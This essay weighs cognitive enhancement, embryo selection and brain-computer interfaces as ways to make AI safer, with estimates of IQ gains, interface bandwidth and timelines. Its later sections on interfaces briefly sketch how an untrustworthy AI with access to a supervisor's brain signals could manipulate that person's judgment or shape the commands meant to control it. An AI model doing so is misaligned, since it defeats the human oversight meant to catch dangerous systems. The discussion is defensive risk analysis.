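The option of waiting for AI also weakens the case for spending on emulation now. If AGI is five years away, the memo estimates that everything the field does before then would shorten the remaining work by about one month, and an extra $100 million would shorten it by about nine days. These figures are largely guesswork, and they assume that a very capable AI will be able to redo most of the earlier research. The early work would be worth far more if machine learning stalled, or governments halted it, before AI became that capable.

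## Enhanced human intelligence as a route to safer machines

Cognitive enhancement avoids most of the difficulties of emulation because it starts with a human brain that already works. Its supporters in the AI debate hope it will produce better researchers, who could then work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Most don't expect it to produce superintelligence directly.

### Researchers beyond Einstein

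Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable in principle but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they compare these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they had found the way to turn lead into gold. Unlike a failed alchemy experiment, a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

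Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to rely on people a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann to make advanced AI safe, whereas many AI researchers hope to hand the problem to an AI. They argue that an AI able to solve it would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Even smarter people might also learn to catch themselves rationalising, until they expected an idea to work only when it would.

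It is unclear whether greater intelligence would bring that kind of self-knowledge. Isaac Newton, one of the most capable scientists in history, spent decades on alchemy.

Enhanced people might help even if they could not solve alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they could design better treaties, laws and professional rules. If they also sped up medicine and science, there would be less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

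### Why their motives might stay human

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and other people could mostly follow their reasoning. Enhanced researchers would need to be capable enough to design a safe machine, but not superintelligent themselves.

This claim is more modest than the one for emulation. An enhanced child would grow up in a human body among other people, and nobody could copy the child's mind or run it at a hundred times normal speed. But the motives humans share include ambition and loyalty to one's own group. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, but they consider the problem manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

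Genetic methods make the first of those conditions hard to meet, because no one can observe an embryo's character. An institution could choose the kindest people only after they had grown up, and those it didn't choose would be free to work on anything, including more powerful AI.

### The reversal test

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and writes online as tsvibt, has set out both sides in a pair of essays. The favourable one, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), uses the reversal test, a way of checking for bias towards the status quo that Bostrom helped to devise. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification.) The argument has three steps:

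- Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk.
- It would be a surprising coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest one.
- So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't regard this argument as a proof, and both premises are open to dispute. Some people would reject the first because a somewhat less able humanity might never have built advanced AI. Others could argue that today's level of intelligence is special for a reason. In the companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen points out that laws, regulators and customs have adapted to people as they are now. A fast change might weaken society's ability to control dangerous technologies.

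The test fairly requires opponents to explain why present abilities are about right. But it compares different levels of intelligence and leaves out the transition between them, where much of the danger might lie.

### Good outcomes need more ideas

Benson-Tilsen also argues that extra intelligence helps good projects more than bad ones. Healing a patient through surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting one open, and getting useful power from nuclear material takes more understanding than making it melt down. If a safe superintelligence must meet much stricter requirements than a dangerous one, then a shortage of good ideas holds back safe projects more than dangerous ones.

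Enhanced human intelligence should help people build safe AI more than it helps them build just any powerful AI, and the difference is greater when there is only one chance. People trying to build any powerful AI can learn from each failure, since a system that is too weak does no lasting harm. But those trying to build a safe one may have to get it right the first time, so they must rely more on theory, where exceptional ability should matter most.

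More intelligent people might also see the danger sooner. Leaders of AI companies don't want to die, and Benson-Tilsen thinks smarter leaders would find the risk harder to dismiss. Leaders would also find it harder to ignore warnings from many people who were plainly more capable and better informed than they were.

### The same people could build dangerous AI

The opposing case is that, unless something changes, many enhanced people would choose to work on making AI more powerful. Many very able people already do this work, which is well paid and prestigious and suits people who like technical puzzles.

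Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why capability research might make better use of people with enhanced intelligence than alignment research would. Capability researchers can run many experiments and see quickly what works, and one new training method can improve many systems. In alignment, a new idea often just rules out an approach, and newcomers have to understand all the earlier constraints before they can contribute. Progress therefore depends more on sequential steps, and extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work.

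The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had the same worry more than a decade earlier. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) stated that it was unclear whether powerful genetic selection would improve the odds of safe AI, because research on general AI is easier for many people to do in parallel than research on safe AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is 20 years away at the present pace and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15, which is still too late. The solution comes first only if enhancement speeds up work on alignment by a factor more than 1.5 times as large as the factor for dangerous AI.

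Regulation might fall behind as well. Persuading politicians and negotiating treaties depends more on time than on brilliant ideas, and nearly all the politicians involved would have been born too early to benefit from enhancement. Benson-Tilsen is particularly concerned about theoretical AI research that needs only ordinary computers, because governments can't detect it the way they can detect a huge data centre.

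In the discussion below the second essay, one participant observed that millions of people have an IQ above 145 (estimates there ran from about 1 million to 11 million) and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. The participant concluded that good strategic judgement might have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was probably the question most likely to decide the matter.

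Benson-Tilsen argues more broadly that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, solving that problem will itself take intelligence. It is reasonable to hope that greater intelligence would solve it over a century, but over twenty years the enhanced people would still be choosing careers in today's society.

Whether enhancing human intelligence makes machines safer depends heavily on how strong the enhancement is. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment would gain most from a few extraordinarily able people, while capability research would also gain from a larger number of moderately able ones. A weak method could therefore help capability research more than alignment.

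### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. In fertility treatment, a clinic fertilises several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo. A laboratory reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

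The average gain over picking an embryo at random depends on these quantities:

- **dₙ:** how far the best of n embryos stands above their average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54, as for the best of ten research projects.
- **√½:** how widely the scores of one couple's embryos vary, compared with scores in the whole population. As *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, the genetic variance among siblings is half the population's, so the standard deviation is √½, or 0.707, times as large.
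- **δ:** how much the trait rises, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of the score when researchers compare siblings.

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so

average gain in IQ points = dₙ × √½ × δ × 15

The comparison has to be between siblings because a score can otherwise pick up the effects of upbringing. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* notes that some early predictors partly identified genes that were simply common in well-off families or ethnic groups. Those genes help predict differences between strangers but are useless for choosing between embryos with the same parents.

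One company's researchers recently tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database. They found a δ of 0.355 for results on a short reasoning test. Short tests are imprecise, so the researchers corrected for measurement error and combined the result with a smaller American sample, which gave a δ of 0.448. The expected gain from the best of ten embryos is then

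1.54 × 0.707 × 0.448 × 15 = 7.3 IQ points

The British figure gives 5.8 points without the correction for measurement error. The company has kept the details of its score secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates from 2014 were higher. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos and found an average gain of 11.5 points from the best of ten. That is what a predictor would achieve if it captured all of that variation. With a δ of 0.448, the variation that the predictor captures has a standard deviation of only about 4.75 points. Applying both figures to other numbers of embryos gives:

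| Embryos to choose from | Gain with δ = 0.448 | Gain with the 2014 assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 5.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 11.9 points | 18.8 points |

Most couples don't have ten healthy embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern's analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the typical number at around five. The best embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant, and the parents then have to use the next one. Gwern estimated that selecting with the best predictor of 2016 would gain about 3 points from ten embryos in theory, but only 0.39 or 0.68 points in two groups of real patients. If the same share of the benefit were lost today, the 7.3 points would shrink to between one and two.

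A small rise in a group's average IQ can greatly increase the share of its members with very high scores. If IQ scores follow a normal distribution, raising the average by 7.5 points makes scores above 160 about seven times as common in that group. But if only 1 percent of children were in the group, the number of people scoring above 160 in the whole population would rise by just 6 percent.

### What companies sell in 2026

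The American company Nucleus Genomics advertises its service with the slogan "Have your best baby". The company says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

*Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, and that professional organisations question its accuracy and clinical use. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, parents would gain about half of it, or 7 points, over choosing at random, since a random embryo would on average fall in the middle. That is close to the gain calculated above. No child chosen for predicted intelligence is yet old enough to show whether such forecasts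 hold for adults. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) also reports that fertility doctors and geneticists are urging caution.

The predictions also work less well for some families. Researchers develop most scores with data from people of European ancestry, and the genetic markers they use can be less informative in other groups. In tests on American children, the sibling study's score kept 89 percent of its effect among Hispanic children, 66 percent among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, though the last group was small. At 66 percent, a gain of 7.3 points would fall to 4.8.

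Choosing for one trait can affect others, and critics of enhancement worry that variants linked to high intelligence might also raise the risk of mental illness or make people less sociable. In *New cause area* (2026), an appeal for funding, Benson-Tilsen replies that higher intelligence generally goes with fewer psychiatric conditions, and that the main exception is a slight association with autism. In the American sample, children with higher scores showed no significant increase in autistic traits. But that result comes from the normal range and may not hold for someone with far more of these variants than anyone has ever had.

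Parents who select for several traits can expect a smaller gain in each. If they give equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated trait, such as a low risk of diabetes, the expected gain in intelligence falls by 29 percent, from 7.3 points to about 5.2.

No federal law in the United States stops parents from choosing among embryos by predicted intelligence, but British clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions. Gene editing is more tightly restricted. Many countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos, and since 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the FDA from considering applications for them.

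### Stronger genetic methods

A gain of 7 IQ points would not take anyone beyond Einstein. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, or about 105 IQ points. In a normal distribution, roughly one person in a trillion would be that able, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

The main hope is iterated embryo selection. Shulman and Bostrom described the steps, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes:

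- Test a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
- Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
- Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
- Repeat until the changes have added up.

Five rounds of selection at 7.3 points each would add about 37 points, though selection gradually uses up the variation it depends on. According to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The cells also need the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes are active, or the embryo will not develop normally.

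Benson-Tilsen estimates that a related laboratory method could shift a polygenic score by ten standard deviations. The available score explained about 12 percent of the variation in IQ, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. Rounding down to one third, the gain would be

10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 IQ points

That would still leave the average child well short of seven standard deviations. But if such children varied as much as other people do, about 120 in a million would reach it by chance. These estimates rest on the large assumption that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them.

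The possible gains below come from Gwern and Benson-Tilsen. They are educated guesses, apart from ordinary selection, where Gwern had data to work with.

| Method | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos | Under 15 points | Too few embryos |
| Choosing among hundreds of embryos | 15 to 30 points | Making eggs from other cells |
| Iterated selection | 50 points or more | Making both eggs and sperm, repeatedly |
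| Editing embryos | Small for each edit | Finding the variants that matter, and avoiding damage |
| Writing a whole genome | The most that genes allow | A cost of about $1 billion, and errors |
| Editing adult brains | At most 30 to 45 points | Reaching enough cells, after development has ended |

Unlike selection, editing requires researchers to know which genetic variants affect a trait. A polygenic score can work by using a variant that has no effect itself but usually sits near one that does, and editing that variant would achieve nothing. Even the right edit adds very little when thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, and every additional edit risks damaging the embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, which he had altered to try to make the babies resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison.

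Iterated selection also has social drawbacks. Gwern estimates that the first optimised embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. Laboratories would probably have to spread that cost over many families, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

### Drugs, training and the adult brain

Drugs and training could help people who are already researchers, without the long wait for children to grow up, but they don't seem to do much. Benson-Tilsen dismisses cognitive drugs, brain training and current brain stimulation as far too weak to create exceptional thinkers, but gives no trial results to support this. Sleep helps people use the abilities they have. An extra year of schooling raises scores on intelligence tests, but it is less clear how general or lasting the improvement is.

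Evolution may explain why easy improvements to intelligence are rare. If a simple chemical change made people smarter without drawbacks, it would probably have spread through natural selection already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law and notes some ways around it. For example, a brain that used far more energy would have been dangerous during a famine, but the extra energy use would matter little to someone with plenty of food.

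Removing lead from the environment is a better investment than most of these. One commenter on *New cause area* wrote that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen agreed that such work deserves high priority, but it mainly prevents harm and won't produce people more capable than von Neumann. It might still improve government and science by helping millions of people, a benefit that those searching for a few geniuses tend to overlook.

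### A researcher in 2053

Embryo selection can now add only a few IQ points, and a child conceived in 2027 would not turn 25 until about 2053. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might make much stronger genetic methods technically possible within five to ten years. If that took ten years, the first children would turn 25 in about 2062. Another participant guessed that useful gains were around 50 years away.

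Both dates are much later than current forecasts for AI. On Legg's forecast, "Minimal AGI" would probably arrive more than two decades before the first enhanced adult researcher.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone should be so confident about short timelines. *New cause area* argues that even if AGI has a median arrival time of under 15 years, safely enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by something like a percentage point. The reasoning is that earlier enhancement helps in any future where AGI would otherwise have arrived between those dates. If h is the chance that it arrives in any given year, the probability of that is

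(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

| Chance of AGI each year (illustrative) | Median wait | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

The last column gives upper bounds, because it counts every arrival of AGI in those ten years as a catastrophe that enhanced people would have prevented. If they would have succeeded one time in five, the top figure falls from 5.2 points to about 1. Raising h, the yearly chance that AGI arrives, from 5 to 20 percent makes the benefit about 450 times smaller. Anyone who broadly agrees with Legg should therefore expect almost no protection from genetic enhancement unless something delays AI for decades. This is a major reason why Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development stopped first.

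Enhancement might affect AI development before the enhanced children grow up. If people believed that much abler scientists were on the way, they might feel less need to gamble on AGI for cures and prosperity. Benson-Tilsen also recognises that AI companies might instead hurry to finish before enhanced people could overtake or stop them. Governments could react similarly if a rival country had an enhancement programme and refused to share it.

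### Who would be enhanced

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team, while Benson-Tilsen assumes that the technology would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impractical. A small group would be easier to direct towards alignment, but could gain great power over everyone else. Open access would spread that power more widely, but also give AI companies more people to recruit.

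Enhanced people could cause trouble as a group without seeking power. Benson-Tilsen warns that the first enhanced people might form a close community and stop correcting one another's mistakes. Both they and others might also trust their judgment too much. If they all became convinced that a flawed AI design was safe, the people meant to catch the flaw would all miss it for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure.

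People willing to use a new and controversial technology to enhance their children's intelligence may care less about rules than most parents, or be more optimistic about technology in general, and they might pass those attitudes on. A child also can't consent to being created for a research programme, and can't be made to join it.

D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't buy. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) criticises companies such as Herasight for pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. If parents mostly want their own children to get ahead, the market will favour traits that help children get into good universities, which may not include patience with an unrewarding safety problem.

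Some people object to enhancement altogether because of the history of eugenics, in which governments sterilised and killed people they considered inferior. In the discussion of *New cause area*, one critic argued that inventors don't control how societies use a technology. The critic expected that if one country adopted enhancement and its neighbour banned it, people in the first would treat people in the second as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen answered that enhanced children would vary widely and overlap with everyone else, and that cheap, voluntary access in liberal democracies would reduce the danger. This answer seems plausible for gains of a few IQ points, but much less so for gains of 50 points.

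### Money for the work

Very little money goes to enhancement as a defence against AI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, planned to give $2 million to $4 million to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment. That is at most 2 percent of the lowest estimate of the cost of developing a strong genetic method.

Fertility companies have a larger market, and Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, has backed Nucleus. The companies' customers mostly want healthy children, and their spending funds better DNA tests and larger genetic databases. Philanthropists who want far more capable researchers could therefore concentrate on what the companies neglect, such as the epigenetic problem.

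One commenter on *New cause area* suggested giving enhancement a modest share of funding as a hedge, in case AI takes much longer than expected. The money would buy little protection in the next twenty years, and some of the people it helped to create might make AI more dangerous. But a strong enhancement method will take at least a generation to produce an adult researcher, so a funder who waits for proof that AI has stalled will then have to wait at least a generation more.

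## Brain-computer interfaces and keeping pace with machines

A brain-computer interface could in principle help adults who are already researchers or officials, so nobody would have to wait for enhanced children to grow up. Supporters say it would make people more capable, let them supervise AI systems that work much faster than they do, and align the interests of people and AI by joining the two. An interface might do one of these things without doing the others.

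### What supporters expect

Merge Labs, a start-up that has raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, mostly promises to increase people's abilities. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a co-founder of Merge in a personal capacity. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, argues in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that people will need help to imagine and understand more once AI is very capable. He considers a device that provides this help "equally important as AGI itself".

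Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, worries more about speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his 2018 complaint that people have a bandwidth problem: "You just can't communicate through your fingers." Musk wanted a faster connection "such that we can be symbiotic with AI", so he also hoped for a lasting partnership.

The 2023 online essay *We have to Upgrade* argues that people as they are now will lose control soon after AGI arrives, and that even an obedient AI would give cruel people more power. It concludes that people have to become superintelligent themselves, perhaps by supplying the emotions and motives of a larger, mostly artificial mind. It estimated that this upgrade was about 15 years away and that people would keep control for about six years.

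Some replies were much less hopeful. One commenter put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero. Another, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety, had come to expect substantial enhancement in 50 to 75 years and thought delaying dangerous AI would be easier than speeding up the upgrade.

### What an implant reads

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close enough to a neuron can detect them. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received an implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about where a cursor should go, the implant sends the pulses wirelessly to a computer, and software converts their pattern into cursor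 movement.

Speech implants work similarly. They record from brain areas that are active when someone tries to speak, and machine learning identifies the intended sounds and assembles them into words.

Brain-computer interfaces detect a user's attempts to do something. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, distinguishes among the number of signals a device can record, the number of brain states that software can tell apart, and what the user wants to express. A recording may reveal a word that the user is only reading silently or has decided not to say, so a device that can detect more gives the user more to confirm or reject.

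A common research implant has about 100 electrodes and Neuralink's has 1,024, while a human brain has 86 billion neurons. Merge Labs hopes to cover much more of the brain with ultrasound, which can penetrate many centimetres. The company would add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound could detect their activity more clearly, which would presumably require gene therapy. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Blania says the work will probably take many years.

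### Human trials in 2026

Neuralink's trials have had more than 30 participants. Seven of them had their operations in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November 2026 the company said the FDA had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the announcement did not give the trial's size or length, and that the implant remains experimental.

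The longest record of everyday speech through a brain-computer interface comes from Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner who lost the ability to speak because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that in just under two years Harrell used the implant to produce over 1.9 million words, at an average speed of roughly 56 a minute. According to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026), Harrell can talk for twelve hours at a stretch.

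In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had used it to speak in real time, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. Neuralink also has a speech trial, and Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that its implant can produce speech in a patient's own voice from before the illness, but the company has not yet published peer-reviewed data.

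Zheng and Meister convert words into bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They count five characters to a word and about one bit per character, because English is so predictable. Applying their method to other speeds gives:

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 |
| Harrell's implant | 56 | 4.7 |
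| A faster experimental speech implant | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

Harrell's implant is slightly faster than an average typist, but a healthy person can talk, which is faster than typing. No trial has shown that an implant makes anyone better than healthy people at thinking, remembering or communicating. The trials aim to restore lost abilities, so they were not designed to show this. According to Sacra, Musk predicted in October 2025 that it "won't be long" before implant users can beat most people at fast-reaction video games. That would be an enhancement, but it would be of little use for understanding an AI's plans.

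Even comparisons between implants are uncertain. Jones (2026) points out in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* that researchers usually score a system only on the words it supports. A hypothetical system that is 95 percent accurate on those words, but supports only half the words someone wants to say, would convey 47.5 percent of them (0.95 × 0.5).

Durability also matters, since few healthy people would accept repeated brain surgery. Scar tissue can gradually weaken the signals that electrodes receive. In Arbaugh's case, some threads pulled out of the brain within weeks, and Neuralink had to change its software to recover the lost performance. Harrell's implant has stayed useful for years, but he is only one person and has had specialist support.

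Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but perform much worse than implants. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of 35 healthy volunteers' brains as they typed. Their software got 29 percent of the characters wrong on average, and 18 percent for the best participant. With electrodes on the scalp, the error rate was 65 percent, and both methods worked less well than the keyboard the volunteers were using.

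### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister have tried to measure the bottleneck in the brain that made Bostrom doubt interfaces as a path to superintelligence. They estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in roughly a billion.

Typing alone would not prove much, because the fingers might be the slow part. Zheng and Meister therefore looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits:

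65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits a second

The champion took in information at about the speed of an expert typist, although this part of the task needed little movement. In another contest, the record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, about 4.9 bits a second.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that a person's rich inner life only needs a faster outlet. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Scientific American also concluded that such an interface would probably disappoint Musk.

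The exact figure is debatable. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates only 13 for English conversation, because listeners can use context to predict much of what comes next. But a limit of 50 bits a second instead of 10 would hardly change the comparison with computers.

A more basic objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises a reply in which Sauerbrei and a colleague argue that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. This is a good reason to build better artificial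 limbs, but reviewing an AI's work is a conscious task.

Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts much of the estimate, even though the company makes implants. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, agrees that it undermines the idea that slow bodies hold back fast minds. Describing simple posture already takes far more than 10 bits a second. With 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each and 10 updates a second, the rate is

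14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

Angle still wants implants that record a great deal of data. A device may need thousands of electrodes to decode one simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. People also want to see a landscape or move their own arm, even if a short description or spoken command would be enough.

Jiang allows that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans or meanings. Nobody has measured such a stream directly, and all existing measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. Jiang expects implants to bring useful gains at first, then diminishing returns as the user's own choices become the slow part. On present evidence, a faster connection would greatly help people with paralysis but do little for healthy people supervising machines.

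### The human share of the work

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how much a slow human step holds back a fast machine. If the human step takes a fraction h of the original time, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

When the human step takes a tenth of the total time (h = 0.1), the whole task is only 10 times faster even if everything else becomes instant.

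Suppose a project takes 600 minutes. An AI works for 540 of them, and a supervisor spends 50 reading and deciding and 10 typing instructions. An interface that made the instructions instant but left the supervisor's thinking unchanged would shorten the project to 590 minutes.

| Speed of the AI's part | Overall gain without the interface | Overall gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 times | 1.02 times |
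| 10 times faster | 5.3 times | 5.8 times |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 times | 10.8 times |
| Instant | 10 times | 12 times |

Doubling the supervisor's speed of thought as well would raise the last figure from 12 to 24. No current interface can do that, and Angle thinks sending more information to the senses is unlikely to help, because they already take in far more than people can use.

The law also explains why companies would be tempted to remove the supervisor. An AI that works without approval can finish the project almost at once, while a rival that keeps a human supervisor still needs 50 minutes, even with the best interface. If competition rewards speed, companies will tend to reduce human approval to a quick glance or drop it.

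A supervisor has to notice what matters as well as read quickly. If 100 AI agents each write 1,000 words of reasoning a minute, a person who reads 250 words a minute can read one word in 400. An implant that let the person read five times as fast would raise this to one in 80, so most of the checking would still depend on summaries or other AI systems. Money spent making those checks reliable would probably improve supervision more than an implant would.

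### Would joining with AI bind its interests to ours?

An implant that did some of the thinking itself could avoid the limit on communication. But a commenter on *We have to Upgrade* argued that such brain-machine hybrids could keep up with AGI for only a few weeks or months. The artificial part would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, until the hybrid was essentially an AI system.

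The hope of symbiosis is that a human and an AI will protect each other because each needs something the other provides. That hope weakens if the AI gains less and less from the human brain. Meanwhile, the human may come to depend on the AI for memory, work and even a sense of self. The connection would then bind the human to the AI's interests, and the human might be very reluctant to shut the AI down even if it were dangerous.

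Joining people to AI systems would not make people's interests agree either. A thousand users could each direct their AI against the others. *We have to Upgrade* acknowledges this problem by saying that people need more wisdom as well as more intelligence, but it gives no method for increasing wisdom through an implant.

### The risks of write access

Some implants already write to the brain by stimulating it. Jiang describes devices that interrupt epileptic seizures, and others that adjust their stimulation to a Parkinson's patient's condition. In one experiment, artificial touch sensations helped a user control a robotic arm. Merge Labs may eventually use ultrasound to influence brain activity as well as read it.

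Writing a useful skill into the brain would be very hard. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to match the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, which normally develop together through practice. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge might be easier to transfer.

Changing someone's mood takes much less precision than inserting a detailed belief. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has occasionally made patients impulsive or unusually elated. An attacker, an employer or an AI might be able to corrupt a supervisor's judgment just by making the person feel calm whenever a particular system requested approval.

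The commenter who doubted hybrids also warned against giving an advanced AI read and write access to human brains unless people already trust it. An AI that is trying to help can understand ordinary speech well, so it has little need for such access. An untrustworthy AI could use it to learn which arguments, fears or rewards work on its supervisor.

Even an interface that only reads brain signals can weaken human supervision of AI. OpenAI expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy brain signals. If the AI being supervised also interpreted those signals, it could shape the instructions meant to control it. Predictive software makes this harder to notice, because users may accept a suggested phrase that is close to what they meant. A separate, simple channel for commands such as "stop" would reduce the danger, and a physical switch might be better still.

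Another concern is that a wireless implant could have the same kinds of security flaws as other connected devices, and thousands of people with the same model would share them. An attacker could then affect many supervisors at once, a common-cause failure among the people meant to act as a safeguard. Recordings of brain activity could also expose emotions or preferences that users never chose to reveal.

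Users also depend on the manufacturer. According to Zheng and Meister, the main companies behind one kind of retinal implant went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. A government that relied on supervisors with brain implants would need to know who would maintain the devices if their maker failed, and whether surgeons could remove them safely.

### Narrower uses

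Brain-computer interfaces might still reduce risk without making anyone superintelligent. One proposal in the discussion of *We have to Upgrade* is to use them to verify agreements. If the leaders of the United States and China signed a treaty on AGI, each could confirm that the other was telling the truth about it. This would require much more reliable mind-reading than is possible today, and leaders willing to accept it. A sincere leader might also be wrong about what a secret laboratory was doing, so inspectors would still have to check data centres.

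Brain data could also help alignment researchers study what people value. When someone chooses between two AI answers, a developer usually learns only which one the person preferred. A brain recording might also show hesitation or distress, which could help researchers identify choices the person would later regret. But someone may feel a flash of envy and disapprove of it, and an AI trained on the reaction alone could learn to satisfy the envy. Researchers would therefore need to ask people which reactions they endorse. They would also have to consider whether the data would help developers build more capable AI.

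The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, has held workshops on these ideas. It did so because shorter forecasts for AGI had led some people to ask whether interfaces or emulation could arrive sooner, as a form of differential technological development. In May 2024 the institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to compare approaches. The institute's summary calls interfaces and other enhancements inside the living body an "expensive, time-consuming, and high-risk pathway" to aligned AGI.

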